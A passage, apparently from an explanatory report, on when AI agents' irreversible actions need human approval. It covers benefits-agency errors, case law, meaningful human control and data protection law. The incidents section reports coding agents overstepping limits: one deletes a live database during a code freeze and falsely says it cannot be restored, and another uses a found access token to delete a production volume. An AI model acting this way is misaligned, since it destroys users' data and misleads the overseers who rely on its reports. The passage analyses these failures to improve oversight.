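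Noble called this a one-off case of human error. Another NHS worker told Nolan that such slips are fairly inevitable when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries. The two views are compatible, since a reviewer who has to correct many bad drafts has more chances to save the wrong one. Noble's account is the only published explanation of what the reviewer did, and it comes from the side responsible for the check.

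The harm in this case was small: one patient worried for an evening. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis, and together they found the AI-generated notes. Nolan does not report whether the practice corrected the record or whether other parts of the health service had received copies. If they had, the correction would need to reach them too, as in the cases of people whom the Social Security Administration wrongly recorded as dead.

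He was lucky to have an appointment the next day, and to be young and healthy enough to find the diagnosis absurd. An older patient with several illnesses might have accepted it. The patient watchdog Healthwatch England has found that patients spot errors in AI-written consultation notes that their doctors miss, according to a summary by AInauten. In one case the notes wrongly recorded serious nerve damage.

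Annie only wrote drafts, so the practice had a human in the loop, and it was the reviewer's click that changed the record. A benefits agency could have the same accident if a caseworker corrected the cleaner's earnings on one screen and then approved the agent's original entry on another.

### Two deleted databases

Coding agents at two private companies carried out the damaging action themselves. The accounts of both incidents rely heavily on statements by the companies involved, which had products and reputations to protect.

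In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, a software development platform. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", when the agent was not supposed to change anything without human approval. The freeze evidently did not block the command. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and wrote that it "should never be possible".

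The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and succeeded. If he had believed the agent, he might have treated a recoverable loss as permanent. When questioned, the agent also wrote that it had "panicked" and ignored instructions. That explanation is poor evidence of why it acted, because a language model can write a plausible one without any reliable record of the cause.

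Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, improving its rollback tools and starting work on a planning-only mode for the agent. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry, named after Lemkin's company, still describes the deletion as "reportedly" carried out by the agent. The entry is a compilation of reports, not an independent investigation.

The second deletion, on 24 April 2026, hit PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. An agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test environment. It came across mismatched login credentials, found an access token on the user's machine, and used the token to delete the storage volume that held the live database. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder,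 Crane, blames Cursor's agent, the hosting company Railway, and the way the industry markets AI safety.

Abdelwahab's post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's version of events. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel the deletion, but the agent used an older programming interface that carried out deletions immediately. The token also gave access to everything in the customer's account, far more than the task required. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the interface the agent used.

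The two companies have different interests but agree on the main sequence of events, which makes it fairly credible. They emphasize different missing safeguards. According to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, Crane complained that the agent could delete things without a user's confirmation. Railway points to the broad token and the lack of a delay. Either confirmation or a delay could have saved the database. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database* advises caution about the details, some of which come from the chatbot's own account.

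The data loss at PocketOS was less severe than early reports suggested. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, reports significant data loss, but Railway says that the backups only appeared to be gone and that it recovered all the data. PocketOS was still out of action for 30 hours, and its customers could not get that time back. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for a person watching the agent to step in.

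### Where the checks failed

In four of the five cases, the people affected found the error or first made it public. Robodebt recipients complained to journalists, the patient and his nurse looked through his notes, and Lemkin and Crane posted about their missing data. A missing database is hard to overlook, but a wrong benefit letter looks just like a correct one, and its recipient may assume the agency is right.

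The failed checks need different fixes. Australia and Michigan had removed the human check from their processes, and restoring it would have required giving the reviewer the power to reject an averaged figure and ask an employer for the real one. The London practice had a capable reviewer but no safeguard against saving the wrong version. At Replit, the limit was an instruction that the software did not enforce. Railway enforced a delay on one route but not on another.

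The time needed for repair also varied, from days to years. Replit's customer and PocketOS recovered their data within days, partly because backups existed and partly because nobody disputed that the deletions were mistakes. The Australian government defended Robodebt for almost three years after newspapers had widely reported wrong debts, and Michigan fought the *Bauserman* case for seven years. Even when an agency is technically able to reverse an action, that does little for a claimant until the agency admits the action was wrong.

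## Why require approval before irreversible actions in particular?

A caseworker can check the agent's work before or after it takes effect. Checking first delays every action, including the great majority that are right. Checking afterwards avoids this delay, but some of the wrong actions will already have done harm that can't be undone. The case for requiring approval beforehand depends on whether that harm outweighs the delay.

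### Comparing the two checks

The argument has four premises:

1. The agent sometimes proposes a wrong action. The chance of this is p.
2. A reviewer catches a share d of the wrong actions and misses the rest.
3. A wrong action that nobody catches causes a loss L. If a reviewer catches it after it has taken effect, the agency corrects it, but a residual loss R remains. If a reviewer catches it beforehand, there is no loss.
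4. Each review costs c. Holding an action until a reviewer reaches it costs a further w.

With no check at all, the expected loss is pL per action. A check beforehand prevents the whole loss from every error the reviewer catches, so its net gain is pdL − c − w. A check afterwards catches the same errors but saves only the part of the loss that correction can undo, so its net gain is pd(L − R) − c. Subtracting the second gain from the first leaves

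pdR − w.

Both L and c have dropped out. The severity of an error, L, helps determine whether checking is worthwhile at all. The case for checking beforehand depends on R, the part of the loss that nobody can undo. Since R cannot exceed L, a trivial action never justifies much delay, even if it is completely irreversible.

Suppose that 1% of the benefits agency's actions are wrong (p), the reviewer catches 60% of those (d), and delay costs £1 per action (w). The reviewer then catches six wrong actions in every thousand. If each would have left a residual loss (R) of £500, catching them early saves £3,000, or £3 per action, which is more than the £1 cost of delay. If the residual loss is £20, the saving is only 12 pence per action, which is less than the cost of delay. The saving equals the cost of delay when R is about £167.

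The table compares two equally severe actions, each with an L of £800. c is £1.50, assuming a review takes three minutes of a caseworker's time at £30 an hour.

| Net gain per action | R = £500 | R = £20 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking beforehand | £2.30 | £2.30 |
| Checking afterwards | £0.30 | £3.18 |
| Advantage of checking beforehand | £2.00 | −£0.88 |

At 2,000 actions a day, checking beforehand saves £4,000 a day in one column and costs an extra £1,760 in the other. All these amounts are invented, and a real agency would have to estimate its own.

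R is the hardest number to estimate because it includes everything that follows from the error. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on when agents should hold back, points out that an early irreversible action leaves fewer corrections available later, so its harm includes all the events it sets off. For the cleaner, R includes the interest on any loan she took out to repay the agency. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends more evidence and more independent review before actions that are harder to repair, which is consistent with the algebra.

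*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter view than the cost comparison, holding that meaningful control over an irreversible decision exists only if someone can prevent or constrain it before its consequences become irreversible. A later check therefore does not count as meaningful control, whatever it costs or saves. The cost comparison, by contrast, would let an agency send harmless but irreversible letters without approval.

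### What the comparison assumes

The result pdR − w holds only if reviewers catch the same share of errors at the same cost before and after the action, and neither is certain. A reviewer who checks beforehand may hurry because claimants are waiting. A later reviewer may have more information, such as a complaint from the claimant, but may also assume that an entry already in the record is right.

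When the catch rates differ, the comparison depends on L again. In the £500 column, checking beforehand loses its advantage if hurried reviewers catch only 35% of errors while later reviewers still catch 60%. In the opposite case, even a perfect later check would gain only £1.50 per action, against £2.30 for the imperfect early one, because so much of the loss cannot be repaired by then.

The comparison also treats R as fixed, although R usually grows the longer an error goes uncorrected. It leaves out the harm done when reviewers reject correct actions, and including that harm would make both checks look less worthwhile.

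The most doubtful assumption is that every loss has a price. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) distinguishes two meanings of an irreversible loss. One is the loss of flexibility, which is valuable because it lets people change their minds later. The other is the loss of something unique, for which no sum of money is equivalent. Deaths by suicide among people who had received Robodebt demands are losses of the second kind. An agency can enter a very large R for them, but the figure would reflect a decision to be careful more than a measurement.

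### The value of keeping a choice open

Environmental economics has a precise version of the idea that irreversible choices deserve extra caution. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examined how uncertainty about environmental costs should affect decisions to develop land. In its example, as Sunstein retells it, the authorities must either preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to logging. If they preserve it, they can still log it next year, but logging cannot be undone. Arrow and Fisher therefore count the loss of that choice as a cost of logging.

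Quasi-option value is the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, credits the concept to Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and to Claude Henry, who published on it separately in 1974.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets the problem out in two periods. The authorities decide now whether to develop the land, and at the start of the next period they learn what each use is worth. If X is the later value of developing and Y the later value of preserving, the option value is

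E[max(X, Y)] − max(E[X], E[Y]),

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The first term is the result of learning the values and then choosing. The second is the result of choosing now, on the averages alone. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns more can still make the choice they would have made anyway.

The same calculation works for a letter. Suppose a correct letter is worth £10 to the agency and a wrong one does £800 of harm that nobody can repair. If 1% are wrong, sending them all gains an average of £1.90 per letter, so an agency that had to decide immediately would send them all rather than none. If it could first find out which letters were wrong, it would send only the correct ones and gain an average of £9.90. The £8 difference is the option value. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors secures £4.80 of it, which equals pdR when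 R is £800.

Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only because the decision maker learns something by waiting. If a letter sits in a queue overnight but nobody reads it and no new information arrives, d is zero and the hold costs the agency £1 for no benefit.

Waiting can also be informative without being worth the delay. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning while land stays preserved from the net value of preserving it. An agency needs a similar distinction because pdR can be positive but smaller than w. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which the option value mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right, which is a further reason not to rely too heavily on the theory. For the agency, getting those valuations right would mean finding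 out how much wrong letters harm the people who receive them.

### Hearings before a benefit stops

American courts considered when review must happen long before any agency had an AI agent. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a U.S. Supreme Court case, New York City residents challenged the way officials ended their welfare payments. The city's procedure already included several human checks. A caseworker who doubted someone's eligibility first discussed it with them, then recommended to a supervisor that the aid end. If the supervisor agreed, the recipient had seven days to request a review by a higher official and could submit a written statement. If that official also agreed, the payments stopped at once. A recipient who later won a full hearing received all the money wrongly withheld.

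The Court ruled that recipients had a constitutional right to a hearing before the payments stopped. Repayment later was not enough, because someone without other resources could lose the means to live while waiting, and the daily search for food and shelter would make it harder to fight the decision. The Court accepted that some ineligible people would go on receiving money during the dispute and that the state would probably never get it back. Justice Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying money it had never owed.

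Six years later the Court reached the opposite result for disability benefits. In 1972 officials concluded from medical reports that Eldridge, who had received benefits since 1968, was no longer disabled. They told him so, considered his written reply, and ended his payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, Justice Powell (1976) wrote that the claim to a hearing before payments end rests on the idea that a later hearing cannot give full relief. The claim therefore depends on R being greater than zero.

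He then named three factors for deciding how much procedure the constitution requires:

- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that additional safeguards would require.

These factors correspond fairly well to the letters above. The private interest covers L and R, the risk of error is p, the value of a safeguard depends largely on d, and the government's burden includes c and w. The Court did not multiply them together, and doing so would have been hard. The parties' figures for how often officials reversed their decisions ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on what they counted.

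The majority held that the written procedure was enough. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so recipients were more likely to have other support, and medical reports were well suited to review on paper. But a final decision after a hearing took more than a year. Justice Brennan wrote in dissent that the Eldridges had meanwhile lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that parents and children were sleeping in one bed. Powell reasoned from what happens in most cases, as does an agency that estimates an average R. Even an accurate average gives little information about the families for whom a wrong decision is ruinous.

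An approval step is a much weaker protection than the hearing that *Goldberg* required. A caseworker can compare the agent's entry with the claimant's report, but the claimant takes no part. The New York officials who reviewed the file before payments stopped were, in effect, humans in the loop, and the Court still found the procedure inadequate because recipients could not speak to the official who made the final decision.

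### Why the state has more reason to wait

Claimants cannot move to another benefits agency, so an agency that makes mistakes does not lose them the way a shop loses customers when it keeps sending wrong bills. Its managers may therefore hear of the mistakes late. Claimants also have fewer ways than customers to limit their losses. One of the programmes in *Goldberg* was for people who could neither support themselves nor get support from anyone else.

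People also tend to presume that official records are correct. Under the statute that governed Eldridge's benefits, courts had to treat the agency's findings of fact as conclusive if substantial evidence supported them. Outside court, banks have closed the accounts of living people because a federal file listed them as dead. A private company's mistake about a person would carry less weight and be easier to disprove.

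An official letter also prompts people to act, since ignoring one can be expensive. The cleaner may start repaying a debt she does not owe, which leaves a later correction with more to undo. Others do nothing, and a later check that relies on complaints will miss the errors they accept. The city argued in *Goldberg* that hearings could wait because most people accepted the end of their payments without a challenge. The Court quoted an observation that an appeal takes a degree of security, awareness, tenacity and ability that few dependent people have.

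These are differences of degree, since a large bank or the only landlord in a small town can have similar power over people. Still, they suggest that an agency should not use an estimate of R from a company that processes refunds.

### Objections to singling out irreversible actions

Waiting can also do irreversible harm. Sunstein notes that in environmental policy every option may bring irreversible losses, and that strictly speaking every act is irreversible because time runs one way. In a benefits office, a late payment can mean missed rent, and a warning about a child at risk may be useless if it is held until Monday. These harms belong in w, and sometimes they outweigh everything else. Suppose the agent proposes a £200 emergency payment that the agency could not recover if it were a mistake. R is £200, so approval beforehand is worth £1.20. If a weekend without food money does the family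 more than £1.20 of harm, the agency should pay first and check later, even though payments appear on Singapore's list of irreversible actions. The *Goldberg* opinion likewise recognised that officials may act first and hold the hearing later where the public is in danger, as when they seize food unfit to eat.

Prior approval therefore suits benefit cuts and demands for money better than urgent help. A claimant keeps receiving her benefit while a proposed cut awaits review. Good design can also reduce the harm caused by delay. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes holding only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval, letting the agent continue with the rest, and reassessing the held steps against current data before they run. The agent could then record the cleaner's new telephone number while a caseworker reviews her earnings.

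A reversible action may also do grave harm. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how far someone can restore or compensate for their effects, but it offers this classification as a supplement to judgments of severity, because an action may hurt people before any compensation reaches them. In practice, though, grave harm is seldom fully reversible. With the earlier values of p, d and w, approval beforehand is the better choice once R exceeds £167. For an error that costs £10,000, a later check would be better only if correction could undo more than 98% of the loss. The few grave actions that meet this condition still need a check before the harm begins. For example, a mass stop to payments due on Friday needs a check before Friday.

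A harder objection is that the label "irreversible" draws attention to single dramatic actions and away from harm that builds up over many small ones. At £20 each, the 5,000 wrong actions a year leave residual losses of up to £100,000. That total does not by itself justify requiring approval, because a delay costing £1 on each of the 500,000 actions would cost £500,000. But the combined harm is often greater than the sum of the individual losses, because ten small errors may fall on the same claimant, or one misunderstanding may affect thousands of people before anyone notices the pattern.

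*The Controllability Trap* (2026), a paper on military AI agents, proposes a remedy that a benefits agency could adapt. Each action gets an irreversibility score from 0 to 1. Reading a database, for example, scores 0, and transmitting permission to fire a weapon scores 1. The agent keeps a running total and must stop when it reaches a limit set by the commander, until a person authorises it to continue. If a routine benefits letter scored 0.04 and the limit were 20, the agent would stop after 500 letters, and a caseworker could read a sample before the next batch. The scores would be rough judgments, but the limit would restrict how many times the agent could repeat a mistake before a person had a chance to notice it.

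Finally, a formal check can make people feel safe without making them safer. Managers who believe that a caseworker reads every letter may give the agent harder cases, and the caseworker may assume that somebody has tested the agent. The benefit of approval depends on d. With an R of £500, reviewers have to catch more than 20% of the errors for the check to be worth its delay. If they catch 10%, the agency in the table loses £1.70 per letter compared with no check, and claimants are hardly better protected. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that if nobody has used or tested a power to stop, it is "a claim, not a fact". An agency's assumption that its reviewers catch 60% of errors is also only a claim until it has been tested.

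## What makes human control meaningful?

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a dispute about weapons. In March 2013, a British defence minister told Parliament that weapons systems would always operate under human control. But two years earlier, a Ministry of Defence note had said that an unmanned aircraft could legally fire based on its own sensors, without human authorisation, if its software correctly applied the laws of war. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns against harm from weapons, compared the two statements in *Killer Robots* (2013). It pointed out that a human always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, and that these limits alone are not enough control.

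Article 36 wanted every individual attack to meet three requirements. The operator must have adequate information about the target area, the reason the system suggested the target, and the likely effects. A human must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. In its view, control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need separate thought. In a later briefing for members of Parliament, Article 36 (2015) added that control must be more than pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt.

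According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), "meaningful human control" had become a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons by 2014 but still has no universally accepted definition. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks" from the phrase, which made it unclear what humans were supposed to control.

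Public administration has the same ambiguity. "Human control over the benefits agent" could mean that managers decide whether to use it, that lawyers approve its rules, or that a caseworker approves the cleaner's letter. An agency can easily have the first two without the third.

### Tracking and tracing

The most influential theory of the subject comes from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018). They first explain why a person's presence is not enough. The person may influence only the less important parts of a process, lack the information to influence it sensibly, or misjudge what the system can do. Criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention and opportunity to hold someone responsible, so blaming a person who had none of these would be unfair and hard to defend in court.

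Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt an account of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that account, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose agoraphobia stops her from going outside to help an injured neighbour may see every reason to go, but her decision doesn't respond to those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the human decision process and derive one condition for meaningful human control from each part of the account.

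**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Testing for it means asking what the system would do if those reasons or facts were different. For example, an image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It gave good results until someone showed it a husky in the snow, which it labeled a wolf.

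A benefits agent could fail in the same way if it entered every wage as weekly, whatever the claimant wrote. If 90% of claimants were paid weekly, the agent would be right about them and wrong about the rest, including the cleaner. It would not be tracking pay periods, because its entry would stay the same if a claimant's pay period changed.

The reasons can be those of designers or legislators rather than the person operating the system. In a benefits agency, the most important are probably those behind the law on entitlement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that choosing whose reasons count is a moral and political judgment. They also accept that a system can be under meaningful control and still serve bad ends. If a commander carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, the weapon is under control and the commander is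 culpable.

Robodebt may be a civilian example, since the software did roughly what the department wanted despite its lawyers' early doubts. On this theory, the scheme might count as controlled, and the officials who ran it would be responsible. Meaningful control therefore cannot be the only standard an agency has to meet.

**Tracing** means that the system's actions lead back to at least one person who designs or uses it, understands its capabilities and moral significance, and realises that others may hold them responsible for its effects. The link can be to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for having decided to drink and drive.

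The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the supplier's engineers know that the benefits agent sometimes confuses weekly and monthly pay, but assume that caseworkers will catch the mistake. The caseworkers know that they answer for the letters, but assume that the engineers have fixed errors like this. Nobody satisfies the tracing condition, even though everyone is conscientious. The engineers could close much of this gap by telling the caseworkers which errors to expect.

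Experts disagree about whether control requires someone to approve each action. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist on a human decision shortly before every attack. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argued that commanders keep enough control if they follow a proper targeting procedure before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control an action from a distance, but they doubt that commanders currently understand such weapons well enough. In their view, approving each action is neither sufficient for control nor always necessary. They disagree with Article 36 on this point, and the disagreement affects whether an official can control a letter by approving its template.

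### Turning the theory into requirements

Tracking and tracing give engineers little guidance on what to build. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes four properties that are more practical. They came from discussions between engineers, designers and philosophers, not from an experiment.

- **An explicit domain.** The designers state where the system can work and where it ought to work. The benefits agent might process a new job but pass on any report that mentions violence at home, even if it is technically able to handle one.
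- **Compatible representations.** The people and the system share an understanding of the task and of each other's limits. If "earnings" means pay before tax to the agent and pay after tax to the caseworker, an entry can look right to both and be wrong.
- **Matching ability, authority and responsibility.** A person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability.
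- **Links to human decisions.** People who make morally important decisions about the system know at the time that they are responsible for them. Afterwards, others can readily identify the decisions that led to a particular outcome.

The matching rule is the most useful for judging an approval step. Ability includes skill, tools and time. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a manager who has the final say over hiring but merely signs off on the AI system's recommendations. The manager has authority but little ability to exercise it without taking part in the assessment.

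AI agents make human control harder because harm can lie in a pattern that no single action reveals. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It declines some meetings each week, always for a sensible reason. Over time the refusals fall mostly on students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader would object to this pattern but couldn't see it in any one refusal.

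A benefits agent might resolve every unclear report in the way that produces the lower payment. A caseworker who sees one letter at a time could find each choice defensible and miss the bias. Baum and colleagues propose that the responsible person write down the agent's purposes, its limits, the values it should respect and the conditions under which it must hand over to a human. That person would then inspect the agent's record over many cases and revise the instructions. They present this as a supplement to intervening in individual cases. Their scheme can include an approval step as one of the handover conditions, but their argument is a good reason not to rely on that step alone.

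### What the law counts as human involvement

Data protection law has its own test of whether a human is really involved. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or based on the person's explicit consent. A benefits agency would normally need to rely on the second exception, and the legislation must include suitable safeguards.

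Under the European data protection regulators' guidelines on automated decisions, finalised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" as a token gesture. The reviewer needs the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the computer's output without any real influence on the result, the regulators treat the decision as solely automated.

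In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended this reasoning to a case in which the computer belonged to one organisation and the human worked for another. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay. A bank had refused a woman a loan, and she wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied scores and its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, neither organisation would have to provide the protections of Article 22, since the bank had a human decision-maker and SCHUFA supposedly made no decision.

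By analogy, a benefits agent's proposed earnings figure could be the real decision if caseworkers lean heavily on it. The analogy is uncertain because the judgment concerned contracts with private companies. Meaningful control depends on whether the caseworker reaches her own view from the claimant's report or simply adopts the agent's. A high approval rate wouldn't settle this. If 1% of proposals are wrong, a caseworker who catches every error still approves 99% of proposals, and one who catches 60% of the errors approves 99.4%.

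In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would list the conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of stating a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The second change would matter little to a benefits agency, which relies on legislation rather than contracts. The current wording applies unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt the amendment.

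The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026.

- Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" in the taking of it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.
- Article 22B restricts such decisions when they are significant and use especially sensitive data, such as health records.
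- Article 22C requires safeguards for significant automated decisions. The organisation must inform the person and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.
- Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

A UK agency may therefore automate many decisions about earnings if it provides the safeguards, while a decision based on a claimant's medical history faces tighter limits. Under the old law, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the UK GDPR, advised that reviewers should weigh a system's recommendation and be able to go against it. *The Future of Agentic AI* (March 2026), published by the DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators that includes the ICO, gives a more recent account of the ICO's position. According to the DRCF, the ICO's rules require traceable logs and meaningful human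 involvement, and organisations should define clear thresholds at which an agent must ask for approval. The DRCF states that the paper is not regulatory policy, and its summary of the rules is stricter than the Act, which allows some decisions without meaningful human involvement.

### When a letter or record change is not a "decision"

These laws protect people from significant decisions, but an action can do irreversible harm without being a significant decision. The cleaner's earnings entry probably counts as one, because it lowers her benefit. A change of address is less clear, because it does not by itself decide anything about anyone's rights, even if a later notice fails to arrive as a result.

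A disclosure is even less like a decision in the usual sense. If the agent sends a claimant's new address to her former partner, it has not ruled on her entitlement to anything. Other parts of data protection law, such as the duties to keep data accurate and secure, still apply, but they don't specifically require a human to approve the message. A letter may also do harm that the underlying decision did not, for instance by giving the wrong deadline for challenging a correct decision.

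The safeguards in Article 22 and its UK replacement include a right to human intervention, but an agency can generally provide it after the decision, when the cleaner may already have acted on the letter. An agency that reviews only what the law calls automated decisions will therefore miss some irreversible actions and review others too late.

### Six conditions

The theories and the legal tests set much the same requirements in different words. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control (someone could stop the system) from institutional control (identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so). FedScoop's commentary on American federal agencies, *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, warns that a reviewer may lack information, expertise, time or institutional support. Together with the regulators' guidelines and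 the tracing condition, these accounts suggest six conditions for an approver.

| Condition | What it means for the cleaner's letter |
|---|---|
| Information | The approver can see her original report, the agent's entry and the consequences of approval. |
| Competence | The approver knows the rules on part-time earnings and the mistakes the agent tends to make. |
| Time | The approver can compare the report with the entry before the letter goes out. |
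| Authority | The approver can correct or stop the letter, and the software carries out that choice. |
| Independence | The approver does not suffer for a reasonable refusal. |
| Responsibility | The approver knows that the decision is theirs and may have to explain it. |

Authority and independence are easy to confuse. Authority is what the rules and the software permit the approver to do, while independence is whether she can do it without serious consequences for herself. The information and time she needs depend on the action. A caseworker can check a new telephone number in a few seconds, but checking a repayment demand that covers two years of irregular work might take an hour.

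This list is a judgment based on several sources, and other authors divide the conditions differently. The conditions describe the approver's position rather than her performance, so a person who meets all six may still trust the agent too much and miss its mistakes.

### Four approvers

The conditions are easier to apply to specific approvers. With any of the following people in the role, the agency could claim that a human approves its letters.

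**The fast approver** is an experienced caseworker with the full file on her screen and the power to stop any letter. She reviews 400 letters an hour, or one every nine seconds. At that speed, she can finish the agency's 2,000 daily letters in five hours. At three minutes each, they would take 100 hours, or a full day's work for about thirteen caseworkers. Nine seconds may be enough to notice a missing name or an absurd amount, but not to open the cleaner's report, find her pay period and compare it with the entry. The approver fails the time condition, and European regulators could well regard her as routinely applying the computer's output. More training would not help much. The agency would have to employ more people, send fewer letters or reserve approval for the letters that need it most.

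**The approver without the source document** has plenty of time, but sees only the agent's summary and the draft letter. Both give the cleaner's earnings as 400 a week. He checks the calculation, finds it correct and approves it. He can catch arithmetic mistakes and bad wording, but almost no misreadings, because the agent has made the same error in both documents.

Data protection law can be a good reason to limit what the approver sees, since it requires organisations to use no more personal data than they need. The agency might show him only the relevant sentence of the report. But if the AI agent selects the sentence, it may leave out the one that matters, so he should at least be able to open the original.

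An approver who is penalised for refusals lacks independence, even if she has the document, the time to review it and the formal authority to refuse. Her manager counts every refusal against her productivity target. If she reviews 150 letters a day and 1% are wrong, she should refuse one or two a day. But each refusal lowers her score, while approving a wrong letter may never have consequences for her.

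Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the protection she needs with the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker can pull to stop the line without being punished. They also want the pay and promotion of anyone who challenges a decision not to depend on whether that decision goes through. The agency has a legitimate interest in discouraging careless refusals, which delay correct letters. It can do this by checking a sample of her reasons instead of counting her refusals.

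**The template approver** is a senior lawyer who approves the wording of the repayment letter once a year. She knows the law, takes a month to review the wording, and nobody would penalise her for her decision. The agent then fills in each claimant's name, earnings and debt, and sends the letter. She controls the template but has never seen the cleaner's case.

She is the hardest of the four to judge. She fails under Article 36's approach, because control has to apply to each attack, or here to each letter. She seems to fail under the UK definition too, since she takes no part in the decision about the cleaner. She might have meaningful control on the views of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven and of Baum and colleagues if she also set limits that the agent reliably followed. For example, she could require it to hold any letter if the claimant's earnings had more than doubled, and she could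 inspect its letters every week.

Approving the template and setting limits might be adequate for reminders about office hours. For repayment demands, it would be adequate only if the limits caught most misreadings before the letters were sent, and the agency would have to show that they did. A limit on sudden jumps in earnings would miss the agent's misreading of a claimant's first reported job, because she would have no earlier earnings to compare. Approving the template is useful for these letters, but it cannot replace having a person compare the figures with the report.

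### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, although they had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human is harmed instead, and the technology's reputation is protected.

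One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots responded wrongly. As quoted in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on the lessons of past disasters for AI, she observed that the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognised, which left the human pilot as the only possible malfunction. The paper finds the same pattern in explanations of Chernobyl and of a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car. It also gives a hypothetical example in which a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of drugs and the hospital blames the nurse who was supposed to catch the error.

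An approval step could put the blame on a caseworker in this way. Suppose the cleaner complains and the agency looks up her letter. The log shows that the fast approver released it at 10:42, so the agency reprimands the approver and closes the investigation. The quota of 400 letters an hour and the fault in the agent both remain. This is arguably worse than having no approver, because the agency has punished someone who could not have prevented the error and has lost a reason to look for its cause.

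One reply is to match responsibility to control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require that responsibility not exceed authority, and that authority not exceed ability. Under this rule, the fast approver cannot be fully responsible for the letter. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) has a similar rule for public offices, under which the people who answer for an outcome should have both discretion and a reason to fear punishment. A person in a moral crumple zone has reason to fear punishment but lacks discretion.

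Baum and colleagues answer differently, by separating answerability from blame. An answerable person owes an explanation, and may be able to justify the action or give a good excuse. Blame is appropriate only if they can do neither. Baum and colleagues also argue that a system's supplier and its user can both be fully answerable for the same harm, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided up. At the benefits agency, "I had nine seconds" would be a good excuse, and the manager who set the quota would then owe an explanation.

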